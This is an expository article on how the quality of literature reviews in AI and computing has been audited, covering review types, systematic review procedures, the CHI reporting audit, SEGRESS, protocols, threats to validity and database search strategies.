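# The quality of literature reviews in AI and computing: what studies of reviews have found

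## Kinds of literature review and the studies that check them

A literature review is a paper that gathers earlier research on a topic and describes it, sorts it or combines its results. Researchers in AI and computing depend on reviews because nobody can read everything a field publishes, and many choose their next project from the gaps reviewers point out. Reviewers differ a great deal in how they look for papers, which ones they keep and what they do with them. Since 2007 some researchers, at first in software engineering, have studied published reviews to check how they were done.

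A primary study is a paper that reports its own data, experiment or system, such as a test of a new model or a set of interviews with programmers. A literature review is a secondary study because its data are primary studies. A tertiary study, or umbrella review, is a review of reviews. *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (2026), for example, covers 30 reviews of research on AI systems that write code. Some tertiary studies only collect the reviews' conclusions. Others are audits, whose authors judge how the reviewers worked.

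### What each kind of review can show

The usual review in machine learning is the survey paper, an overview of a topic by an expert or a team. Most survey papers don't explain how the literature was searched or selected. *A Literature Review of Literature Reviews in Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one on large language models that draws on more than 600 works, concentrates on models with over 10 billion parameters, and arranges the research under pre-training, adaptation, use and evaluation. Such a paper gives newcomers an expert's arrangement of the field and a view of its open problems. But readers can't tell whether the selection is fair unless the authors explain how they made it, and a claim such as "most methods of this kind improve accuracy" is reliable only if the selection is fair.

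In a mapping study (usually called a scoping review outside software engineering), the reviewers state how they searched for and selected papers, then classify and count them. For *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (2026), the reviewers searched databases, followed up citations by hand, and sorted the papers by the quality problems they report, the remedies they propose and the research methods they use. A mapping study can show that one problem has drawn many papers and another hardly any, but not whether a remedy works, because the reviewers don't combine the papers' results.

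In a systematic review, reviewers find, select, appraise and combine studies by a stated, repeatable procedure. *Artificial Intelligence in Elementary STEM Education* (2025) is a systematic review of AI in the teaching of science, technology, engineering and mathematics to young children. The reviewers rated the studies with a standard checklist and gave the stronger ones more weight in their conclusions. This was warranted because 45% of the studies lasted less than four weeks and 38% had fewer than 50 participants. Readers of a systematic review can therefore learn both the answer and how far to trust it. But the review is still limited by the literature it covers. If researchers publish their successes and shelve their failures (publication bias), even a careful reviewer will combine only the successes.

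A meta-analysis also combines the studies' results statistically. *Application of AI in Multilevel Pain Assessment Using Facial Images* used each study's counts of right and wrong classifications to fit curves that summarise how well AI models detect pain in a face. The reviewers had to leave out studies that reported too little accuracy data, so the pooled figure describes only the studies with usable numbers.

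Ralph and Baltes (2022), in *Paving the Way for Mature Secondary Research*, use an invented example to explain why meta-analysts use statistics. Ten experiments compare students who program in pairs with students who program alone. Four find that pairing hurts, three find that it helps and three find no significant effect. A reviewer who counts votes would conclude that pairing hurts, even if the three favourable experiments were large and rigorous, the four unfavourable ones were small and flawed, and the three inconclusive ones showed a clear effect when pooled. A meta-analyst would estimate the size of the effect from the combined results, taking into account the size of each experiment, and would either exclude the poor studies or include their quality in the model.

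Ralph and Baltes sort the reviews of software engineering into seven types:

| Type | Studies it covers | What the reviewers do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc review | Any, chosen because they are useful | Discuss them | Background, theory, position papers |
| Scoping review (mapping study) | Any | Sort them into categories | Describing an area |
| Meta-analysis | Quantitative, with the same or overlapping variables | Pool the results | Estimating an effect |
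| Rapid review | Quantitative | Pool the results, with shortcuts | Decisions that cannot wait |
| Case survey | Mostly qualitative case studies | Turn each case into coded data and test hypotheses | Explaining and predicting |
| Meta-synthesis | Qualitative | Reinterpret the findings as one account or theory | Explaining |
| Critical review | Any; a sample is enough | Argue a point about how a field does research | Changing research practice |

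Of the types in their scheme, the ad hoc review is closest to a survey paper. They consider it unfit to support claims such as "x causes y", since authors can pick the evidence that suits them. They also use "systematic review" more loosely than many people do, to mean any review with a replicable selection of studies, including mapping studies. A reader who sees the term therefore can't assume from the title alone that a review appraised and synthesized its studies.

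Ralph and Baltes want software engineers to write fewer mapping studies. They see a mapping study as a pilot for a real synthesis and think it belongs in workshops and poster sessions. *Guidelines for performing Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (Kitchenham and Charters, 2007) recommends mapping studies when a topic is very broad or the evidence is thin, because they show where there is enough evidence for a full review. The two pairs disagree mostly about what deserves publication. Neither thinks a mapping study can tell a practitioner which method to use.

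### The steps of a systematic review

Kitchenham and Charters divide a review into planning, conducting and reporting. Planning starts with the question, which they frame by population, intervention, comparison, outcome and context. In one of their examples, about estimating the cost of software projects, the population is software or web projects, the intervention is a cost model built from many companies' past projects, the comparison is a model built from one company's own projects, and the outcome is the accuracy of the estimate. The question determines which studies are relevant and which facts the reviewers must collect.

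Next the reviewers write a protocol, a plan for the search, the selection criteria, the appraisal and the synthesis. It is meant to make them less likely to pick studies or analyses that suit what they already expect. Some revision is normal, and Kitchenham and Charters expect reviewers to refine their criteria as they go.

Reviewers write a search string, the exact query they enter in a literature database. They can build it from the parts of their structured question. The 2026 mapping study of AI-based software, for example, joined synonyms such as "AI software" and "AI-enabled software" for the population, and terms such as "quality assurance" and "quality model" for the intervention. Kitchenham and Brereton (2013), in *A Systematic Review of Systematic Review Process Research in Software Engineering*, recommended dropping the advice to build strings this way. They preferred that reviewers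 first find a small set of relevant papers by hand and test the string against it. After the database search, many reviewers add snowballing, which means going through the reference lists and citations of the papers they have found. The share of all relevant studies that a search catches is called its sensitivity, or recall. Low sensitivity is hard to correct later because most of the later steps only remove papers.

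Screening means deciding which records meet the inclusion criteria, usually from titles and abstracts and then from full texts. Two people often screen separately and compare their decisions. Cohen's kappa, the common measure of their agreement, is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Next, in quality appraisal, the reviewers judge how trustworthy each included study is. Many computing papers call this quality assessment. Reviewers may use the ratings to exclude weak studies, to weight the evidence, or only to describe it. During data extraction, they fill in the same form for every study and must notice when several papers report the same research. Kitchenham and Brereton's own review included 68 papers, which reported 63 distinct studies.

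Synthesis combines what the reviewers extracted, using meta-analysis when the data can be pooled statistically and qualitative or narrative methods otherwise. Careful teams repeat the synthesis without the weak studies, or without one or two very large ones, to check whether the result changes. To decide what to report, reviewers can follow a guideline such as PRISMA 2020 or SEGRESS, its adaptation for software engineering. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) used SEGRESS.

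### From medicine to computing

Systematic reviewing with meta-analysis developed in medicine in the late twentieth century, when doctors could no longer keep up with the research. Iain Chalmers founded the Cochrane Library, the best-known collection of such reviews, in 1993. In *Procedures for Performing Systematic Reviews*, Kitchenham (2004) adapted three sets of medical guidelines for software engineers. The proposal was part of a wider campaign for "evidence-based software engineering". Kitchenham acknowledged that software engineering was at a disadvantage because it had far less empirical research than medicine and less rigorous methods.

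The 2007 guidelines moved away from the medical model. Kitchenham and Charters relied on interviews in which David Budgen and colleagues had compared research practice in software engineering with practice in other fields, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Clinical medicine scored 0.17, while education and nursing each scored 0.83. Software engineers can seldom run randomised trials or hide from participants which technique they are using, and the participants' skill affects the result. Kitchenham and Charters therefore added methods from social science. They also warned that software engineers would have to combine studies of widely different designs, whereas a Cochrane reviewer can usually insist on randomised trials. Kitchenham and Brereton later reviewed the research on review methods from 2005 to mid-2012 and found that the difficulty of appraising mixed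 kinds of study was among the most common complaints, along with the time a review takes and the poor fit of computing's digital libraries for broad searches.

The method spread anyway. *Landscaping Systematic Mapping Studies in Software Engineering* (2019) counts 119 mapping studies whose authors said they followed the guidelines of Kai Petersen and colleagues, and 12 that cited no guidelines. Researchers in human–computer interaction took up PRISMA. Machine learning researchers adopted the method later and with less enthusiasm. *Distilling Information from a Flood* (Henderson and Brunskill, 2018) suggested that the field might borrow systematic review and meta-analysis from medicine, fourteen years after software engineers had begun to do so.

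### How researchers audit reviews

Most audits collect the reviews in a set of journals or on one topic and score each on the same checklist, with items such as whether the reviewers stated their inclusion criteria. Kitchenham, Brereton and colleagues planned an early audit of this kind in 2007, in *Protocol for a Tertiary study of Systematic Literature Reviews and Evidence-based Guidelines*. They searched 10 journals and 4 conference proceedings by hand and published the result in 2009 as *Systematic literature reviews in software engineering*. According to *Secondary Studies in the Academic Context* (2020), that audit covered 20 reviews, and its successors covered 33, 67 and 116.

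The 2026 tertiary study of code generation still uses the four questions of DARE, a short appraisal instrument from medicine that the 2007 guidelines recommended. Its 30 reviews averaged 2.45 out of 4, but only one author scored them, which is a weakness. For *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026), two people separately scored 28 papers, 18 of them reviews. They agreed on 69% of the items, with a kappa of 0.47, before discussing their differences. A half-point difference between two reviews may therefore be due more to the scorer than to the reviews.

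An auditor can also rerun a step of a review, such as the search. Achkar, Gollub and Potthast (2026), in *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science*, gathered 1,212 reviews with stated search strings and ran simplified versions of the strings over the titles and abstracts of the works the reviews cite. On average, a string recovered 34% of its review's references. This is weak evidence against the reviewers. The simplification removed database-specific features of the strings, as Achkar and colleagues point out, and a reference list also includes background works that no search string was meant to find. To rerun a search fairly, an auditor needs the original databases, settings and dates.

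The most demanding check compares two reviews of the same question by separate teams. If the method is repeatable, the teams should find much the same studies and reach much the same conclusion. Kitchenham and Brereton list two early tests of this kind in software engineering, from 2010 and 2011. There are few others, because each test requires doing the whole review twice.

### Reporting quality and conduct quality

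Reporting quality is how fully a review describes what its authors did, and conduct quality is how well they did it. A review can be strong in one and weak in the other if, for example, its authors screen every record twice but don't mention it, or draw a complete flow chart of a poor search.

Audits mostly measure reporting, because the published paper is usually all the auditor has. *Literature Reviews in HCI* (Stefanidi, Bentvelzen and colleagues, 2023) examined 189 reviews from human–computer interaction venues up to August 2022 and found that 13% reported inter-rater reliability, a measure of agreement such as kappa. Readers can't tell from that figure how many teams had a second person check the decisions. For *Toward Living Narrative Reviews* (2025), researchers asked people who had written computing surveys how they had worked. One described weeding out near-duplicate papers as more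 art than science, and kept the projects he knew had achieved something. Such choices rest on expertise and may be good, but published papers rarely report them.

An auditor can check what reviewers did by using their working files, such as the list of records, the screening decisions and the extracted data. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2025), in *Research Artifacts in Secondary Studies*, looked for such material in 537 software engineering reviews from 2013 to 2023 and found some in 31.5%. The share reached 62% in 2023, but only 30.4% of that year's reviews had files in a permanent repository.

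Some medical auditors score reporting and conduct separately. *Reporting and methodological quality of systematic reviews underpinning clinical practice guidelines* (2025) covers 90 reviews on low back pain, which met on average 83% of the PRISMA items and 79% of the items in AMSTAR 2, an instrument for conduct. Only 22 of the 90 earned a "high" overall rating for conduct. But AMSTAR 2 also partly measures reporting, because raters rely on the paper to judge items such as whether the reviewers justified their exclusions and reported who funded the included studies. A low audit score therefore mainly means that readers cannot verify the work. A high score is encouraging because it shows that the reviewers knew what to report, but it does not prove that the search was good.

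### Which fields have been audited

Software engineering has the longest record of audits. Stefanidi and colleagues covered human–computer interaction, and the 2026 study that scored generative AI reviews covered information systems. Auditors have also examined reviews of AI in education. In medicine, *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) checked only whether 50 reviews of AI systems for diagnosis had used the standard tool for appraising diagnostic studies.

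Survey papers in core machine learning have been checked far less, partly because of how auditors choose their samples. The 2026 tertiary study of code generation kept 30 reviews and excluded 28 others as informal reviews without a systematic approach. That is sensible if the aim is to score systematic reviews, but it leaves out the kind of review that machine learning researchers read most.

The large exception is the work of Zhao and colleagues, who collected 3,099 reviews from the preprint server arXiv and used a language model to check each one for six features. One feature was whether the review stated PRISMA-style inclusion and exclusion criteria. Fewer than 20% of both peer-reviewed reviews and preprints did, though the share rose by more than 10% between 2015 and 2024. The check covered only whether criteria were reported, not whether they were sensible or whether anybody applied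 them.

Most work from 2025 and 2026 has addressed other questions. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) criticizes machine-written surveys for resembling one another and missing influential papers. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, audited the citations in 50 AI survey papers. *SurveyLens* (2026) is a benchmark for automatic survey writing that uses 100 human-written surveys from each of ten disciplines for comparison. Its computer science surveys average 14,700 words and 128 citations. These averages are useful for imitating the structure of a survey, but word counts and citation checks do not show how the human authors found the works they cited or what they left out.

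## Checking the stated method, the protocol and the limitations

Before reading about any of the studies in a review, a reader can spend ten minutes checking whether the authors say what kind of review they wrote, whether they had a protocol that others can see, whether they followed a reporting guideline such as PRISMA 2020, and what limitations they admit. A reader who finds none of this information will struggle to check anything else, and audits in human–computer interaction and software engineering suggest that this happens often.

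### An audit of reviews at CHI

*An Umbrella Review of Reporting Quality in CHI Systematic Reviews* (Rogers, Hirzle and colleagues, 2024) is the closest look at these matters. It examines whether reviews published at CHI, the main conference in human–computer interaction, report enough for somebody else to repeat the work.

They wrote and registered a protocol. Then, on 18 June 2021, they searched the digital library of the ACM, which publishes CHI's papers, for CHI papers containing both "systematic" and "review". Removing duplicates left 693 records. Two of the seven researchers screened each record, and a third broke ties. They kept only papers whose authors somewhere claimed to have worked systematically, which excluded papers that followed the usual steps without that claim. That left 51 papers, and they added one that the search had missed. Eleven of the 52 were reviews of apps or other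 things that aren't literature, so the results cover the other 41.

The team scored the reviews' reporting with two checklists. PRISMA 2020 (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses) has 27 items, or 42 counting sub-items, and its developers wrote it mainly for reviews of health treatments. ENTREQ has 21 items and is meant for syntheses of qualitative research, such as interview studies. The team applied PRISMA to 24 reviews and ENTREQ to 35. Eighteen reviews got both because they mixed the two kinds of synthesis or because it was unclear which kind they were.

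Two people scored each review separately, then settled their differences in a discussion that the first author usually moderated. An item earned two points for "yes", one for "partially" and none for "no", and scorers who couldn't decide gave the higher mark. The team had marked the early papers more strictly than the later ones, so the first author rechecked all the scores at the end.

| Part of the review | What the items cover | PRISMA points | ENTREQ points | Share of possible points |
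|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and rationale | Why the review is needed, what it is meant to answer | 85 of 96 | 42 of 70 | 76.5% |
| Search and selection | Databases, dates, queries, criteria, screening, numbers of papers | 174 of 288 | 238 of 420 | 58.2% |
| Analysis and synthesis | Methods of combining, features of each study, results | 328 of 720 | 264 of 630 | 43.9% |
| Bias and limitations of the whole review | Missing evidence, certainty, limitations, funding, competing interests | 104 of 384 | no items | 27.1% |
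| Data collection and appraisal | Who extracted what, and how they judged the studies | 80 of 240 | 45 of 350 | 21.2% |
| Identification and documentation | Title, abstract, protocol, registration, shared data | 33 of 288 | no items | 11.5% |

The percentages are calculated from the sums in the paper. Two of the printed percentages, 77.78% for the question and 43.56% for synthesis, don't match those sums. The appendix also lists 33 reviews under ENTREQ, while the text gives 35, but this difference would change each ENTREQ score by at most about two points.

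Of the 24 reviews scored with PRISMA, two gave the full date of the search and six described the search completely. For 21 of the 41 reviews, the team couldn't clearly determine which papers were in the final set, in some cases because a link to the list no longer worked. This is probably the most damaging gap the audit found, because without the list nobody can check a count, notice a missing study or update the review.

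Only three of the 41 reported appraising the quality of the studies they reviewed. In one other paper, "appraisal" meant screening papers for relevance.

In 29 of the 41 reviews, the authors sorted papers into categories and reported how often each category occurred, so these were effectively mapping studies, though not labelled as such. Ten others consisted mainly of narrative summaries, and two contained a meta-analysis. The authors all described their reviews as systematic in some way, if only in a passing sentence. Of the 24 reviews scored with PRISMA, eight were identified as systematic reviews in the title and five more in the abstract.

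Fifteen of the 41 teams cited a published method or guideline, and nine of these cited PRISMA, but the teams rarely explained how they had followed the one they cited. A reader who sees "we followed PRISMA" should therefore look for the completed checklist, or at least a flow diagram with numbers in it.

None of this seems to have hurt the papers' reception. Sixteen of the 41 won an award at the conference, one of them for best paper.

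The audit covers one conference, CHI, up to mid-2021. PRISMA 2020 came out in 2021, so most authors who used PRISMA had only the 2009 version. Some also wrote under page limits that CHI later dropped. CHI reviews published since then may be better reported.

### Whether medical checklists fit

One objection to these scores is that a checklist made for medical trials will penalise reviewers for leaving out things they had no reason to include. Rogers and colleagues accept much of this. They had to discuss or reinterpret almost every item before they could use it. All 24 reviews scored zero on PRISMA's list for abstracts, because nobody could fit its 12 items into the 150 words that CHI allows. Many of the items on synthesis concern meta-analysis, which only two teams had attempted. Neither checklist was designed for giving marks, and Rogers and colleagues say plainly that a low score doesn't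 make a review poor.

The item scores in the paper's appendix allow a rough test of how far the misfit explains the results. Five PRISMA items on synthesis deal with effect measures, the causes of differences between studies' results, and sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the synthesis under different choices. Without those five, the PRISMA score for synthesis rises from 46% to 65%, so the checklist made synthesis look worse than it was. Dropping the impossible abstract item lifts the score for documentation only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Giving the date of a search or a list of the papers included is not specific to medicine, so the objection has little force for documentation.

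Some researchers in human–computer interaction think two teams reviewing the same question should get the same results. Others think any reading of qualitative work depends on the reader, and they don't regard a reviewer's perspective as a bias to be removed. They want reviewers to write openly about how their own background shaped the findings. Rogers and colleagues are sympathetic to this view, but they found no such reflections in the reviews either.

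They recommend that the field mainly write its own guidelines, but also change its reviews to fit the existing ones. They offer a set of guiding questions instead of a new checklist, and review authors may skip a step if they explain why. For instance, a team studying how papers define "game enjoyment" may have no reason to judge whether each study's results are valid. They also ask peer reviewers not to reject a paper merely because it falls short on some of these points.

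Software engineers have gone further and written their own guideline, *SEGRESS* (Kitchenham, Madeyski and Budgen, 2022). They started from the same problem, that PRISMA 2020 is designed for quantitative reviews while most reviews in software engineering are mapping studies or qualitative. They compared its items with those of three other lists: PRISMA-ScR for scoping reviews, ENTREQ, and RAMESES, which is for reviews of how and why an intervention works in a particular setting. The three researchers matched the items separately and then discussed their disagreements. Every item on the other lists had some counterpart in PRISMA 2020, so they kept PRISMA's structure, widened the definitions, and stated which kinds of review need each item.

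| What authors should report under SEGRESS | Systematic review | Mapping study |
|---|---|---|
| All sources searched, with end dates, and the full search strategy | Required | Required |
| A citation and description of every included study | Required | Required |
| Risk of bias in each study | Required | Optional |
| How certain each finding is | Required | Not required |
| Where to find the protocol, or why there is none | Required | Optional |
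| Registration | Optional | Optional |
| Limitations of the evidence | Required | Not required |
| Limitations of the review process | Required | Required |

By this standard, most of the CHI authors could have left out appraisal and a protocol if they had called their papers mapping studies, but they should still have given the search dates and the list of papers. It therefore helps to identify the type of review before judging anything else in it. Authors who call their work a systematic review and draw conclusions about what works must meet the requirements in the middle column.

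There is little evidence so far that SEGRESS improves reviews. Kitchenham and colleagues tested it by finding published examples of its items and by rewriting the report of one of their own earlier reviews. They found rating certainty the hardest part, because it is subjective and reviewers must judge the rigour of their own search. They also warn that following SEGRESS makes papers longer, and suggest moving some material into the protocol or a supplement.

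### Protocols and registration

A protocol lets readers compare what the reviewers planned with what they did. Rogers and colleagues point out that without one, reviewers may collect papers for one question, find something more interesting in them, and change the question. The papers then no longer fit, because the search was designed for the original question. Registering a protocol means posting a dated copy publicly, for example on the Open Science Framework. This makes later changes visible and lets other teams know that somebody is already working on the topic.

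None of the 24 CHI reviews scored with PRISMA mentioned registration or said that a protocol existed. The auditors assume that most teams did plan their work, though none published a plan. Two teams reported changing course, one to adjust its categories and the other to sharpen its selection criteria, so they must have had some plan.

Some authors seem to be confused about what a protocol is. A protocol is the plan for one particular review, whereas PRISMA is a checklist that is the same for every review, though people do call it a protocol. In one review, the section headed "Protocol and registration" contained only a reference to PRISMA.

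In a manifesto presented at CHI in 2023, Rogers and Seaborn wrote that researchers in human–computer interaction disagree about what counts as a systematic review, how to conduct and report one, and whether such reviews have a place in the field at all. They added that hardly any journals or conferences tell authors what they expect. They also surveyed 48 colleagues and reported the answers in *An Informal Community Survey on Research Synthesis & Systematic Reviews*. Most considered a protocol necessary, but saw registration and having two people screen each paper more as best practice. Opinions on quality appraisal were mixed, and many said it depended on the type of review. Respondents who said that reviewers should follow an established method, and who named one, named PRISMA, which isn't a method for conducting reviews.

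People who answer a survey like this usually care about review methods, as Rogers and Seaborn acknowledge, so opinion in the wider field is probably laxer. Even so, many people who think about reviews seem to believe a protocol is necessary, yet no reviews at CHI, the field's main conference, published one, at least until 2021.

If a review has a protocol, it is worth checking whether the protocol predates the main search, whether the published question is still the planned one, and whether the authors explain what they changed. The CHI audit is a fair model. Its authors ran trial searches in the month before registration, registered the protocol, then ran the final search and posted the list of records they found. Their reading of some checklist items shifted as they worked, so the first author revised the scores. They published the reason for each score, which lets readers dispute any of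 them.

How much a missing protocol matters depends on the review's conclusions. It usually does little harm in a mapping study that counts papers by topic, since a reader can recount them. It does more harm when reviewers conclude that one tool beats another, because they may have chosen the selection criteria after seeing which studies favoured which tool.

### Twelve lessons from software engineering

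Software engineers had been complaining about poor reporting for some years before SEGRESS. For *Reporting Systematic Reviews*, Budgen, Brereton and colleagues (2018) searched five leading journals from 2010 to 2015 for systematic reviews. They wanted reviews that could help people teach or practise software engineering, and they noted how hard it was to extract the information. They found 178 reviews according to the abstract, but 158 according to the body of the paper. Of these, 74 seemed useful. On close reading they discarded half of the 74 because they could find no specific conclusion or couldn't trace the conclusions back to the data.

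The lessons are based on the 37 reviews that remained. Two people separately extracted the data from each one. The team asked the original authors to check the data from their reviews. Authors replied for 23 reviews, and none wanted more than small wording changes.

| Lesson for authors | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| 1. Set out the inclusion and exclusion rules separately, for example in a table | All 37 had rules, but some were hard to find or unclear |
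| 2. Say how many people made each selection decision and how they settled differences | Six reviews gave no account of this; in another, a second person checked only 5% of the decisions |
| 3. Draw a diagram with the number of papers left at each stage | The auditors found this the most useful summary of the process |
| 4. Report every kind of search, including those that found nothing | One team left snowballing out of its account of the search because it had added no papers |
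| 5. Give the exact period covered and the date of each search | Very few gave the date of the search |
| 6. Say how the review treats papers that are "in press" | Journals often put papers online before assigning them to an issue |
| 7. Explain where the quality questions came from and who did the scoring | Seven of the 27 teams that appraised studies didn't say how they had organised the scoring |
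| 8. Explain the purpose of appraisal and keep it apart from selection | Ten teams used quality scores to exclude studies, often with an arbitrary cut-off |
| 9. Count studies, not papers, in the analysis | One paper can report several studies, and some reviewers mixed the two counts |
| 10. Name the form of synthesis used for each question, and use the quality scores in it where possible | Only 13 of the 37 described their form of synthesis |
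| 11. Put the key findings in one block or table, with the evidence for each | Findings were scattered over the last sections, and few authors listed the studies for and against |
| 12. Call findings "conclusions" unless strong evidence and expertise support a "recommendation", and then state its strength | Few reviews contained explicit advice for practice |

Several of these problems come from bad arrangement more than from missing work. Budgen and colleagues found the account of who selected the papers under planning in one review, under conduct in another, and in a few only in the discussion of limitations. The last two lessons matter most to people who want to use a review. The auditors were experienced researchers reading closely, yet they often disagreed about what a review's conclusions were, so a practitioner with only an hour is unlikely to do better.

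The sample is biased, probably in the field's favour, because it contains only reviews with usable findings from good journals. The auditors say they saw no marked difference in the many others they read and rejected, but they didn't score those. They also admit that they arrived at the lessons through discussion, without a systematic procedure. Kitchenham and colleagues later compared the nine things Budgen's team considered essential with PRISMA 2020 and found a matching item for each. That is some support, although Budgen worked on both papers.

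### What authors admit

Software engineers usually discuss weaknesses under the heading "threats to validity", a phrase from experimental research. Two teams have collected what reviewers write there. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *A Map of Threats to Validity of Systematic Literature Reviews*, gathered 316 reviews published between 2004 and mid-2015 (178 systematic reviews, 132 mapping studies and six meta-analyses). They sorted the reported threats into the standard types for empirical research. Most reviewers wrote about internal validity (whether something in the conduct of the study distorted its results) and reliability (whether another team would get the same results). Few discussed construct validity (whether the study captured what it set out to study) or external validity (whether the findings hold elsewhere). Reviewers also seldom said what they had done about a threat.

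Ampatzoglou, Bibi and colleagues (2019) examined 449 reviews from 2007 to 2016 in *Identifying, categorizing and mitigating threats to validity in software engineering secondary studies*. Only 165 (37%) reported any threats to validity. The team drew up a checklist of 22 threats, grouped under study selection, data validity and research validity. They listed one or more remedies for each threat and had a panel of experts judge how well the remedies work. Authors can use the checklist when writing a review, and readers can use it when judging one.

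Kitchenham and colleagues think it goes too far to conclude that nearly two thirds of the reviewers gave no thought to what might be wrong with their work. The procedure for a systematic review is designed to prevent many of these threats. Wide searches reduce the risk of missing unpublished or obscure results, and having two people screen each paper guards against one person's preferences. A team that did these things and described them in the method section has dealt with the threats, whether or not it lists them again. Kitchenham and colleagues add that a tally of the threats reviewers mention can't show which ones they ought to mention, and that some threats apply only to one kind of review. Mapping studies, for example, can suffer from a biased classification scheme but not from a lack of comparable studies, which is a problem for meta-analyses.

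They also object to working through a fixed list in a separate section, because much of it will repeat the method section. They give the example of Ampatzoglou and colleagues' paper, which presents its search strings, and its comparison of the papers found with those in earlier tertiary studies, under both the method and threats to validity. Under SEGRESS, authors should discuss only what they haven't already explained. A mapping study that followed the guidelines and its protocol, and didn't appraise the studies it included, needs no limitations section.

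The argument holds only if the method section describes the safeguards, and many method sections don't. Only nine of the 24 CHI reviews scored with PRISMA fully described the screening, and six of Budgen's 37 didn't report who had made the decisions. A review with a full method section and no list of threats deserves the benefit of the doubt, but readers have no grounds to trust one that lacks both.

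A limitations section can also be nearly empty. In the CHI audit, 17 of the 24 reviews (about 70%) included some discussion of the limits of the review process, but only six (25%) covered more than one stage of it. Often the authors only repeated which years or venues they had covered. Nine reviews were explicit about the limits of the evidence itself. In 16 reviews the authors had included their own papers, and hardly any commented on it.

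PRISMA 2020 separates limitations of the evidence from limitations of the review process. The evidence may be limited because the included studies are few, small or badly designed, or because they answer a slightly different question. The process may be limited by the reviewers' choices, such as reading only papers in English, searching few databases, or having one person screen the records. In either case, it helps to say how the weakness probably affected the findings.

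Take an invented review of 40 studies on whether coding assistants help beginners to finish programming exercises faster. Its authors might write this:

> We searched Scopus and the ACM Digital Library for papers published from January 2018 to March 2024. We may have missed papers that appeared elsewhere or at other times.

This is true of every review ever written, and the reader knew it from the method section. The same authors might have written this instead:

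> One of us screened all 1,200 records. A second author rescreened 300 of them and recovered two relevant studies that the first had dropped. At that rate, about six more are missing from the other 900. Both recovered studies found that the assistant made no difference, so the average speed-up we report may be too high. Of our 40 studies, 26 had no comparison group. We are fairly confident that beginners like these tools, and much less confident that the tools save them time.

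The second version gives a decision, a check on that decision, the probable direction of the error, and the finding that the error affects. A reader can act on this, perhaps by treating the reported speed-up as an upper limit.

Budgen and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only five journals and chose reviews that were useful for teaching, so research-oriented reviews might be reported differently. They also describe what they had seen of research-oriented reviews. They name two parts of their data extraction that required judgement. The first was deciding which form of synthesis each team had used. They compared their labels with those that earlier researchers had given to six of the same reviews, and changed one label as a result. The second was identifying each review's conclusions, so they wrote to the original authors.

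## Checking the search

A reader can't tell from a review which studies its search missed, and few readers have time to redo the search. They can check which databases the reviewers used, which terms, fields and years they searched, and whether they tested the search before relying on it. However, the CHI audit found that papers often omit these details.

### Databases

Some literature databases, such as the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore, hold mainly their publisher's own work. Indexes such as Scopus and Web of Science list papers from many publishers, and Google Scholar covers almost anything that looks scholarly, including theses and preprints. Of the 1,212 computer science reviews that Achkar and colleagues collected, 649 used Scopus, 439 the ACM library, 387 IEEE Xplore and 346 Google Scholar.

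Searching many databases takes extra time because their contents overlap. *On the Performance of Hybrid Search Strategies for Systematic Literature Reviews* (Mourão, Pimentel and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed the searches of three software engineering reviews, each of which had covered at least seven databases. Scopus returned four of the five relevant papers found in Web of Science and six of the seven found in Compendex, another index, but none of the ten found in the ACM library. For these topics, a team that already had Scopus would have gained more from adding the ACM library than from adding another index.

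Reviewers disagree about whether to search Google Scholar. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026) left it out because earlier assessments had found many irrelevant results and a large overlap with the ACM and IEEE libraries. *Usage Patterns of Programming Languages and Tools* (2026) added it because Scopus, IEEE Xplore and the ACM library had produced few relevant papers. Both decisions are defensible. Only one of Mourão's three reviews used Google Scholar, which returned 11 of the 14 included papers, more than any other source, but reviewers had to go through 466 results to find them.

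A database's query limits sometimes affect how reviewers search it, or whether they can. The reviewers of programming languages and tools also wanted to search ScienceDirect, the library of the publisher Elsevier, but it limits the number of operators such as AND and OR in a query, and their string had too many. *Grey Literature in Software Engineering* (2021) had to split one string into 24 queries because Scopus limits the length of a search. If a well-known database is missing from a review, the reason may be a limit like these, and it helps if the review gives it.

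In *Toward Effective AI Governance*, Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier reviews of how organisations should govern their AI systems. They searched only IEEE Xplore and the ACM library, for peer-reviewed papers in English from 2020 to 2024, and included nine of the 55 records they found. This choice of databases can leave out work by lawyers, political scientists and ethicists, who also write about AI governance but seldom publish with IEEE or ACM. *AI & Society* and *AI and Ethics*, for example, are Springer journals. The search also required "AI governance" or "AI compliance" in the title or abstract, so it would have missed a review that used only "artificial intelligence governance" or "AI regulation".

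Ribeiro and colleagues called their paper a rapid review, acknowledged that searching only two libraries was a limitation, and printed the search string, fields and years, so anyone can repeat the search. They concluded that few reviews describe concrete governance mechanisms. The nine reviews they examined came mostly from computing venues, so they are reasonable evidence that computing researchers have written little about such mechanisms, but poor evidence about the literature on AI governance as a whole.

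### Search string, fields and dates

In a typical search string, OR joins the synonyms for each part of the question and AND joins the groups. Suppose a team is reviewing tools that use language models to repair faulty programs. Its string might be:

("language model" OR LLM OR transformer) AND ("program repair" OR "bug fixing" OR "patch generation")

Adding a synonym to a group catches more papers, and adding another group removes some. For example, a third group for "evaluation" would exclude every paper whose abstract reports results without using that word or one of its listed synonyms.

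Even specialists often make mistakes in their searches. *Search Strategy Formulation for Systematic Reviews* (MacFarlane, Russell-Rose and Shokraneh, 2021) cites checks of published medical searches that found at least one error in about nine in ten, such as a misspelling, a missing synonym or an OR where the searcher needed AND. The same operator can also work differently across databases. NEAR/5 allows up to five words between two terms in Web of Science but only four in Embase, a medical database, so a team that pastes one string into every database may be running different searches.

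Most reviewers search titles, abstracts and keywords. A full-text search also finds papers that mention the topic only in passing, which can multiply the screening work. *Establishing a Search String to Detect Secondary Studies in Software Engineering* (2019) cites an earlier comparison in which searching titles and abstracts worked better than searching full text. A full-text search makes more sense when reviewers are looking for a detail of the method, since authors may leave it out of the abstract.

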